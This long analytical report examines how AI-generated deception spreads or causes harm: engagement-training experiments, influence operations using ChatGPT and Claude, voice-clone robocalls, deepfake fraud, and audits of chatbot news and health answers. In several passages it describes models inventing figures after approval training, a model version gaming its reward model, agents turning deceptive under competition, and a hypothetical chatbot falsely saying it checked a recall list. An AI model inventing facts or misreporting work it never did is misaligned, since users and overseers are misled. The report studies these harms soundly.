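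Qwen's disinformation rate rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 of the 1,024 test posts to 49. The increase is worrying, but the percentage is so large mainly because Qwen started so low. Llama also won more approval after the same training, but its disinformation fell by 28.9%, from about 80 posts to 57, which was still more than Qwen produced after training.

For the film-character readers, El and Zou average the four relative changes and get an increase of 71.1%. Qwen's small starting figure strongly influences that average. Averaging the two models' rates instead gives 4.72% before training and 5.23% after, an increase of about 11%. Across both sets of readers, the win rate rose in all eight cases, while disinformation rose in only three.

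Part of the 188.6% rise may also be due to chance. The untrained Qwen model didn't depend on who the readers were, but its disinformation rate was 1.66% in one half of the experiment and 2.70% in the other, presumably because El and Zou generated a new batch of posts. After training on posts and comments, the rate was 4.79% in both halves, a rise of 188.6% from the first starting rate and 77.4% from the second. Llama's two starting rates differ by 1.92 percentage points, almost as much as its largest fall of 2.25 points.

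### Most of the "disinformation" was unsupported numbers

GPT-4o was instructed to check only whether a post introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the source. It would therefore pass a post that invented a quotation and fail one that added a correct figure from elsewhere.

El and Zou checked 20 of these judgments by hand. GPT-4o had missed one of the ten posts they considered disinformation and wrongly flagged one of the ten they considered clean. Most posts are presumably clean, so even rare false alarms would matter. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of clean posts and missed 10% of disinformation posts, Qwen's true rates would be about 0.7% before training and 4.3% after, almost a sixfold rise. The relative increase depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which ten posts are far too few to establish.

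The paper's example of disinformation concerns a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The source article reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model gave no figure, the version trained only on winning posts gave the correct one, and the version trained on posts and comments wrote that the blast had killed 80. The distortion is very small, and 80 might have been closer to the truth because early death tolls often rise, but the model had no basis for that figure.

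Changing 78 deaths to 80 seems to fit the believable, low-harm type of misleading post that got the most retweets in the 2023 study. Hardly anyone would find 80 less plausible or act differently because of it. El and Zou are more worried, arguing that wrong numbers in a crisis can fuel panic and mistrust. The harm depends on which number changes. If a post about a genuine insulin recall at the Northgate pharmacy got one digit of the batch number wrong, the error would be just as small and believable, but someone might inject insulin from a recalled vial.

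El and Zou did not rate the posts for believability or harm, so we can't tell from their data which type became more common. Their closest measure of harm was a second check for posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour. With film-character readers and training on comments, the number of these posts rose from about 16 to 19 for Qwen and from 10 to 14 for Llama. With demographic readers, it fell slightly on average. The check was also unreliable, as GPT-4o missed four of ten posts that El and Zou themselves judged to encourage unsafe behaviour.

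### How selection changes what a model writes

A short calculation shows how far choosing between two posts can change a model's output. Suppose that a share p of its posts contain an invented number, and that such a post beats one without an invented number with probability w. Among the winning posts, the share with an invented number is then:

share among winners = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

The first term covers articles where both posts contain an invented number, and the second covers those where only one does. If w is 0.5, readers are indifferent and the share stays at p. If w is below 0.5, the share falls, as it did for Llama. The readers had not seen the article, so they could not have rejected posts because the numbers were invented. Llama's posts with invented numbers may have been worse in other ways.

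If w is 1, the share almost doubles, which is the most that one round of selection can do. For Qwen, it would rise from 1.66% to 3.29%, but both versions trained with film-character readers exceeded that, at 3.97% and 4.79%. Either the 1.66% was unusually low by chance, or Qwen did more than copy the invented numbers in the winning posts. Training on vivid, specific posts may have made it more likely to add details of its own.

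Invented numbers can't be the main reason for Qwen's higher win rate either. GPT-4o flagged 4.79% of the posts, and half of those would have won anyway. Even if all of them had won, they would have added only 2.4 of the 7.5 points. The inventions look like a by-product, much like the inaccurate claims in the British persuasion experiments.

El and Zou ran only one round of training. If posts with invented numbers won 60% of the time and the company retrained the model on the winners each round, their share would grow from 1.66% to about 9.6% after ten rounds. A modest preference can therefore change a model a lot if the preference stays the same from round to round.

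The British experiments also tested two ways of training models on the reactions of real people, using Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised the accuracy of the models' claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. In the other, a second model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

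Copying successful examples thus improved accuracy, but searching for the most effective reply reduced it. The effect of training for approval on truthfulness varies, which is consistent with the opposite results for Qwen and Llama. Competition can still push stronger models towards deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents built on models such as Gemini and Kimi became more deceptive when winning was their only goal, though they had no human audience.

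### Simulated readers are a poor guide to real ones

El and Zou tested real people's preferences only in the sales simulation. They showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one by the version trained on sales pitches and customers' comments. People chose the trained version 520 of 925 times (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresenting the product, which would be about one of the 49, so the result shows that people liked the new style but doesn't show that they rewarded deception.

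Real social media users might also react to false posts differently from simulated readers. El and Zou acknowledge that people can use outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the small set of simulated readers a significant limitation.

More recent work supports that criticism. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used past experiments in which the news site Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen visitors. They asked models which of two headlines had got more clicks. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that El and Zou trained, was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right 72.1% of the time.

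Giving simulated readers personalities may make them worse at predicting what real readers prefer. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten personas with a prompt for a generic reader on 188 Upworthy headline tests with a clear winner. Using GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winning headline 42.0% of the time and the generic reader 61.7%. The panel did better in a less controlled comparison on Reddit, so the Upworthy result may not hold everywhere.

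Models also seem to be poor at predicting what people like. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues studied 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. When asked to write more engaging answers, models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among real users, answers with emotion and striking expression tended to get more votes, and those with explicit reasoning slightly fewer. If GPT-4o mini has the same bias when acting as a reader, it may have rewarded precise figures that real users would have ignored.

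Training on real data fixes much of this. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 86.5% after Jung and An fine-tuned it on Upworthy's click records. A company that used such a model to choose or reward text would be training for what people actually click on. El and Zou's results can't show whether that would produce more or fewer false claims.

### Companies already train on engagement

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta collected past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to give higher scores to wording that got more clicks. Meta then trained AdLlama to write text that scores highly.

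A ten-week randomised test with 34,849 US advertisers in early 2024 compared AdLlama with a model that imitated good ads. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers using it created 18.5% more ad versions and still chose which ones to run. The test measured clicks, views and use of the tool, but not whether the ads' claims became less accurate.

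Meta has also trained chatbots for engagement over many rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model mainly on the preferences of paid annotators, with some signals from users, and tested new versions on the public. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement.

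Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but the people who used it chatted 2.9% less. It had learned to score well on the reward model rather than to appeal to users, and it also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat reward-model win rates above 65% as a warning sign. They track refusals, preachiness and formatting, among other things, but list no measure of false claims in the chats.

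No published study seems to have trained a model on real likes or reposts and then counted the false claims in the model's posts. Meta could do this with data it already has.

An AI company can also refuse to train a model for a customer. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs. Anyone with a downloadable model can avoid that check, and the training takes little computing. El and Zou's main experiments, which covered two models, three simulations and both sets of readers, took about 75 hours on a single data-centre chip.

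## Influence operations that use language models

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political groups and marketing firms have used ChatGPT and Claude to help run such operations. When OpenAI and Anthropic ban the accounts, they sometimes publish how much the operators produced and how far it spread. One operation published almost 9,000 articles that drew little response, while another published only about 100 and got into the news.

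### How the Breakout Scale grades reach

Investigators seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve, let alone how many people it persuaded. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore grade operations by how far their content spread, using a scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) for researchers who have only public data.

| Category | How far the operation got |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
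| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat its claims |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

An operation's category on the scale does not depend on views. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation supporting an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. OpenAI put it in Category 4 because Argentinian news sites had published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. A pro-Russian operation in the same report ranked lower, in Category 3, although one of its tweets had more than 150,000 views.

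The scale also doesn't measure most kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) places an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, in Category 2. The operators had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. They also compiled profiles of people in Iran that included arrest histories. These activities could put someone in serious danger even if no posts spread.

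*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but not those that can succeed without wide exposure.

Companies also have to use judgement when they apply the scale. Anthropic put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. It put a Malaysian operation that also used several platforms in Category 2 because the operation had not reached genuine communities. A difference of one category may therefore mean very little.

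### Thousands of articles with few readers

Anthropic traced one commercial influence operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that seems to have taken whichever political side its customers paid for. LKM used Claude to write new articles and to rewrite real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake local news sites. Each site had its own account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and shared them.

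Most of this content got little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the operation Category 2. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a genuine audience, so the low engagement may partly reflect a lack of time. But LKM had registered the sites in mid-2025, and the report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least several months. Visible engagement could also understate readership, because LKM designed the articles to rank well in search engines, and people who find an article through search may read it without liking or commenting.

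In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. The study *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. The site's output doubled after the change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Readers found the newer articles about as credible and persuasive as the older ones, according to Dolan's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (2025).

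The operators may have expanded the site for other reasons at the same time, so AI might not have caused the whole increase. Doubling the number of articles also doesn't necessarily double the readership. Total readership doubles if each new article attracts as many readers as the old ones did, but it stays the same if a fixed group of visitors reads a fixed number of articles, because each article then gets half as many readers. Persuasion tests can't show which of these happened, because they give participants the articles to read.

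### One prompt, 57 views or 150,000

The tweet with more than 150,000 views came from an operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food". Its operators were linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. They used ChatGPT to write posts that praised Russia and its allies and criticised Ukraine and the West. Some posts appeared under the Rybar name and others through accounts with no declared connection to it.

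An operator once generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than whether AI had written the tweets.

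The tweets in the batch presumably resembled each other in believability and harmfulness, yet one got about 2,600 times as many views as another. In the 2023 study, content was associated with a much smaller difference. A believable, harmless tweet would be expected to get about 5.4 times as many retweets as an implausible, harmful one from a similar account (3.17 ÷ 0.59).

Dividing views by followers removes most of the gap. The popular tweet got about 0.25 views per follower and the unpopular one about 0.07, so the difference shrinks from 2,600-fold to less than fourfold. But these tweets are the two extremes of one small batch, and OpenAI counted the followers in January 2026, possibly some time after the tweets were posted.

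Follower counts don't fully explain how many views a video gets. In another operation, "Stop News", OpenAI (2025) found a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers and 56 videos presented by an AI newsreader. One video had 63,300 views and another had 87. TikTok's recommendations probably account for some of the difference, because the most viewed video got more than 30 views per follower. The operation's YouTube channel, with a similar number of followers, had 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared those videos or that the media had cited them, so a high view count doesn't necessarily mean that people shared the videos.

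Fish Food had a large audience, but its effect is unknown. OpenAI did not see mainstream news outlets pick up Fish Food's content. It also found no activity in Africa that matched the interference campaigns one operator had drawn up. The most ambitious of these had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

### Getting into the news

In Anthropic's cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media, which already have an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and told Claude to avoid formatting that would make the text look machine-written. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the material, and Anthropic rated the operation Category 4.

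A radio broadcast has no view counter, so it is hard to say how many people heard the scripts. It is also hard to measure the audience for the captions, headlines and voice-overs that an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet had Claude write for television. At least some of that text went on air. Some of the counts Anthropic could find were small. A Telegram post that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had produced with Claude got about 2,000 views.

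Operators who don't control a broadcaster can try to place articles in other people's publications. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) gives this operation's rating as 4 and a Russian operation's as 5. The Iranian operation was rated two categories higher than LKM with about one-ninetieth as many articles. It used outlets that already had readers, while LKM had to find readers for 70 new ones.

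The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", was the first that OpenAI had put in Category 5. None of the five operations in its May 2024 report was rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Dark Clark mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake research centre and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees wrote much of what the centre published, but the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

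But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using it for campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Most of what the highest-rated operation generated was therefore never meant for the public. The reports are also weak evidence of success, because people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

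These cases can't show how far AI-written propaganda spreads on average. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and no company can report on operations it failed to detect. Even for operations with a large audience, the effect on opinion is mostly unknown. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can make foreign influence campaigns bigger and better, but considers it an open question whether they change public opinion.

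### From outputs to views

A simple formula shows how a type of content can be common among a model's outputs and rare among the posts people see, or the reverse. Suppose that a model produces N outputs, and a share o of them are of one type. That makes N × o outputs. If operators post a share p of these, there are N × o × p posts, and if each post gets v views on average, the type gets N × o × p × v views in total. To find its share of all views, divide by the same product summed over every type. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

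share of views = (o × p × v) ÷ (sum of o × p × v over all types)

The formula is true by definition if its three quantities are right, so its usefulness depends on how well someone can estimate them.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 false posts about the Northgate pharmacy. A hundred give the wrong closing time, and 900 tell customers to stop taking their insulin because aliens have swapped it for a mind-control fluid. The operator posts half of the first type and a tenth of the second. The views per post are an invented baseline of 1,000 multiplied by the retweet multipliers from the 2023 study, which are 3.17 for believable harmless posts and 0.59 for implausible harmful ones.

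| | Wrong closing time | Alien insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 900 |
| Posts | 50 | 90 |
| Views per post | 3,170 | 590 |
| Total views | 158,500 | 53,100 |
| Share of views | 75% | 25% |

The wrong closing times make up 10% of outputs, 36% of posts and 75% of views. Someone who sampled only what people saw would therefore think the model mostly produced harmless errors, when most of its outputs were dangerous nonsense.

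The result is sensitive to its inputs, and the multipliers are the weakest of them because they describe retweets, not views. Drolsbach and colleagues' later data give view multipliers of 0.91 for high believability and 0.92 for high harm. Using these instead cuts the closing-time posts' share of views from 75% to about 35%, and the insulin posts get the rest.

The operator's selection matters nearly as much. If a script posts everything automatically, p is 1 for both types, and with the original multipliers the closing times get only 37% of views. An operator who discards silly posts therefore helps make the visible content more believable than the model's output.

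A single account can matter more than either. If one of the 90 insulin posts in the original example went out through an account with a huge following and got 150,000 views, like the Fish Food tweet, the insulin posts would have about 202,500 views in total, and the closing times' share would fall from 75% to 44%. The average views for a type can depend on one or two posts, so a forecast based on the text alone could be badly wrong.

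### What changes each factor, and who can see it

| Factor | What changes it | What an AI company can see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs | Operators' requests, the model's training and its refusals | Everything its own service produces |
| Chance of being posted | Operators' selection and automation | Only the posts it finds and matches to its records |
| Views per post | Followers, fake accounts, adverts, ranking and removal | Public counts on the posts it finds |

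Operators largely set the mix of outputs because they choose the subject, but training a model on what audiences reward can also change the mix, as can refusals. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

In the Bangladesh operation, one person ran a script called "fake_news_3.py", which had Claude write 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube well in advance. With so little human selection, the mix of posts probably stayed close to the mix of outputs.

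Operators can raise the number of views by buying or building accounts. A Facebook Page called "Kenya Watchtower", which posted pro-Russian content, was previously named "Farmtown5", so OpenAI suspects that the operators acquired it from an unrelated supplier. The Malaysian operation ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Its software let customers set how many artificial views each target would get, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. Platforms include views from fake accounts in their statistics, even though nobody has read the posts.

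Ranking algorithms and adverts can also show a post to people who don't follow the account. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who had studied Facebook's recommendation system and planned to combine ordinary posts with adverts. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

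Removing a post stops it from gaining more views, but how often this happens depends on the platform. Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, while X had done very little, according to researchers quoted in RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Removal lowers total views, but it changes each type of post's share of those views only if moderators find some types more often or sooner than others.

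An AI company can observe the first factor best, but only for its own models. The operator behind the Kenyan page also used Google's Gemini. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Sometimes the most important part of an influence operation involves no AI, or none that the AI company can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. OpenAI's models did not write the site's articles, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's records alone would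 have shown the promotional posts but not the articles.

Anthropic says it cannot see what happens once an operation is live. To find out, investigators search the web for text that matches the model's outputs, which is how OpenAI found six of the seven Fish Food tweets. The operators may never have posted the seventh, or someone may have edited or deleted it. Some operators remove dashes from ChatGPT's text to disguise its origin, which also makes exact matches harder to find. The share of outputs that investigators find is therefore a minimum for the share that operators post.

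Operators sometimes inadvertently reveal how their campaigns are doing when they ask chatbots to polish progress reports or build dashboards that track views, though the chatbot's developer can't easily check those figures. In a case from Anthropic (2025), the operators let Claude decide when their fake accounts should comment on, like or reshare other people's posts. Anthropic could see part of the distribution plan as well as the text, but the social media platform decided who saw the posts.

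Platforms have the view counts that AI companies lack, and the two already exchange leads. Meta's tip led OpenAI to the operation behind the Kenyan page, and Anthropic sends platforms details of the accounts it finds. If AI companies and platforms also matched outputs to view counts, they could calculate all three factors for an operation, at least for text that operators posted with little editing.

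## Deception that reaches people without resharing

An AI company can match its model's outputs to view counts only if somebody posts those outputs. Some deception reaches its target directly, through a phone call, a video meeting or a chatbot's reply, and can do all its damage without anyone sharing it.

### A robocall to likely voters

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a recorded phone message in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, traced the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, and an acquaintance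 turned it into audio for $150 with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. That is the closest figure to a view count in this case, but fewer people probably heard the message, since some calls will have gone unanswered and Kramer told investigators that he had targeted about 5,000 people. The average AI-generated post in Drolsbach and colleagues' data had far more views, at 2.80 million. But Kramer's list consisted of likely Democratic voters in New Hampshire, whereas hardly any viewers of a typical post on X could have voted there.

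The message had to convince only those voters, and Kramer tailored it to them. He included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He also made the calls appear to come from the phone of a former state Democratic Party chair who was campaigning for Biden in the primary, partly because people are more likely to answer a local number. Someone who rated only the script for believability would have missed both the voice and the number. When the former chair returned one of the missed calls that followed, the woman who answered said that President Biden had called her.

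The calls harmed any voters who stayed at home because of them, and the former chair, who spent that evening and the next day correcting the message. The FCC does not estimate how many people the calls kept from voting, and it didn't have to, because the law on misleading caller ID requires only an intent to defraud or cause harm. It fined Kramer $6 million, or $2,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had checked, so the fine doesn't measure the damage. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought.

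### Fraud by impersonation

A fraud can succeed by deceiving just one person. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer. He was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues (Fortune, 2024). Everyone else on the call was fake, and police told reporters that the scammers had used YouTube video and audio of the real people (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, the South China Morning Post reported. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

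A general audience's rating of believability would help little here. Most people would distrust a request for a secret transfer, as the employee did at first. He changed his mind because he saw familiar colleagues, whom a stranger would not have recognized. A larger audience might even have ruined the fraud, since anyone who could reach the real finance chief could have exposed it. One company bore the whole loss, and the obvious number to record is the amount of money it lost.

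The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the newest official US figures, which cover complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, 22,364 complaints involved AI, or 2.2% of all complaints. Their losses came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The table shows some of the main types, with averages calculated from the FBI's totals.

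| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment, much as in the Arup case. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently, and to fake celebrity endorsements. Victims reported losing far less, just over $5 million, to callers who imitated a relative or friend in distress. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39%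 of the losses.

Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm some of these crimes do. The FBI lists 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866. These crimes would rank near the bottom by financial loss, although hardly anyone would call them the least harmful.

The totals are also uncertain because they depend on what victims report. The FBI points out that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Others may have mentioned AI for a different reason, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

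The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). But this adds little evidence about AI. The group's figures for AI-enabled fraud, cryptocurrency crime and online crime as a whole are all about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by the same factor to allow for unreported crime. That doesn't correct for victims who reported a fraud without knowing that AI was involved.

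### Who is deceiving whom in a chatbot conversation

Kramer and the Arup scammers used AI to deceive other people. A chatbot can also give its own user a false answer.

A user who asks a chatbot to write a fake insulin recall from the Northgate pharmacy and sends it to a neighbour is deliberately deceiving someone, as Kramer was. Suppose instead that a customer asks the chatbot whether the pharmacy has recalled her insulin. If the chatbot confuses two batch numbers and tells her that hers is safe, it has made an error. If it tries and fails to open the list of recalls, then tells her it checked the list and found nothing, it has misled her about something it could have reported correctly. She is in the same danger either way. A better source of recall data might prevent the mix-up, but it wouldn't stop a model from reporting checks it never made.

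Chatbot audits mostly check answers against the facts. This can reveal false answers, but a grader who sees only the answer usually can't tell whether the model made a mistake or misled the user despite having better information.

### Audits of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest of these audits with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found that 45% had a significant issue, which the EBU and BBC define as a problem that could materially mislead the user. The security industry association ASIS International reports that 81% had at least one problem when smaller ones are included.

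The 45% figure includes answers with sourcing problems, so it doesn't measure how many contained a false statement about the news. The graders found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of answers, such as crediting a news outlet with an incorrect claim that it hadn't made. Another 14% had only other kinds of significant issues. Gemini raised the average, as the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other chatbots. A chatbot that misquotes an outlet can also harm it, just as Kramer's calls harmed the former party chair.

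The assistants had improved a little by the time of the EBU study. In that study, 37% of their answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots only about false claims that are already circulating. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026.

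These rates vary from month to month, and no single one is very informative. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, found false claims in 28.5% of 330 answers in June 2025. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20% for July, and the August figure, which made headlines, was 35%. Each audit uses only ten false claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points to the rate.

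The overall rate also mixes model errors with deliberate misuse. NewsGuard tests each claim on the chatbots with a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt (Dataconomy, 2025). Someone who asks neutrally, or who already half believes the claim, may end up misinformed. Someone who writes a malicious prompt knows the claim is false and wants help spreading it, so the chatbot's answer doesn't fool them.

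Suppose chatbots repeat false claims for 9% of neutral prompts, 15% of leading ones and 60% of malicious ones, an average of 28%. The average would be the same if the rate were 28% for each type, but ordinary users would then get about three times as many false answers to neutral questions. An AI company would therefore want to see the three rates separately.

Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims online, and several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about these examples.

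### Audits of health answers

More than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to OpenAI figures in the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). The editorial describes a study in which chatbots left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage and recommended giving infants water.

A wrong answer of this kind has to convince only the person who asked, who may be worried and have no doctor available. The chatbot format may also make the answer more convincing, since Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found that false medical claims seemed more credible coming from a chatbot than in a news article. The editorial mentions chatbots that suggested heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history. Most people who get that answer will be fine, but it could be fatal for someone who is having a heart attack.

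Few audits grade errors by how dangerous they are, but *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, has a lowest grade for answers that are completely inaccurate, potentially harmful or misleading. Graders marked 5.4% of the chatbots' answers as incorrect, and half of these got the lowest grade. Answers from human experts did worse, with 17.3% incorrect and 9.8% in the lowest grade. Graders found no incorrect answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but marked 12.5% of Llama's as incorrect.

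Those models are now old. *Clinical Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.3 Responses to Patient-Oriented Questions on Scoliosis* tests a more recent one, but it gives experts' average scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and answers can score well on average even if one of them is dangerous.

Error rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, researchers asked six chatbots 62 questions each about cancer. Of the 372 responses, 72 (19%) contained what the researchers called hallucinations, meaning invented names, unsupported claims or incorrect information. The chatbots declined to answer 116 times, and the rate among the other 256 responses was 28%. A patient who gets no answer isn't misled, so 19% is the better measure of harm per question, while 28% is the better guide to how far someone should trust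 an answer.

To estimate how many people a chatbot misleads, its operator needs to multiply the error rate by the number of queries it answers. If each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users asked one question, and one answer in a thousand was dangerous, it would give 230,000 dangerous answers a week, none of which would show up in data on reposts. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and the true rate could be much lower or higher.

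### Why repost counts can't rank these cases

The retweet multipliers from the 2023 study don't apply to deception that nobody reposts. If outputs were ranked by reposts alone, the Arup fraud would rank the same as a chatbot privately telling someone the wrong closing time for the Northgate pharmacy, because neither was reposted.

For private deception, a better calculation is:

expected harm = people contacted × chance that each believes it and acts × harm to each person who does

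In the Arup case, the deception reached one person, who believed it, and the loss was US$25.6 million. The robocall reached at most a few thousand people, and the share who believed it and the harm per person deceived are unknown. If the calls had kept one in a hundred of Kramer's 5,000 targets at home, 50 votes would have been lost. The persuasion experiments, in which chatbots changed people's minds in individual conversations, give some idea of the share of people who would believe a political claim.

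Believability may affect whether people share a claim on social media. It still matters in a private deception because it affects whether the target acts, and only the target has to be convinced. Harmfulness was associated with fewer retweets in the 2023 study, but it doesn't limit the reach of a private deception in this way, because the message doesn't need to be reshared.

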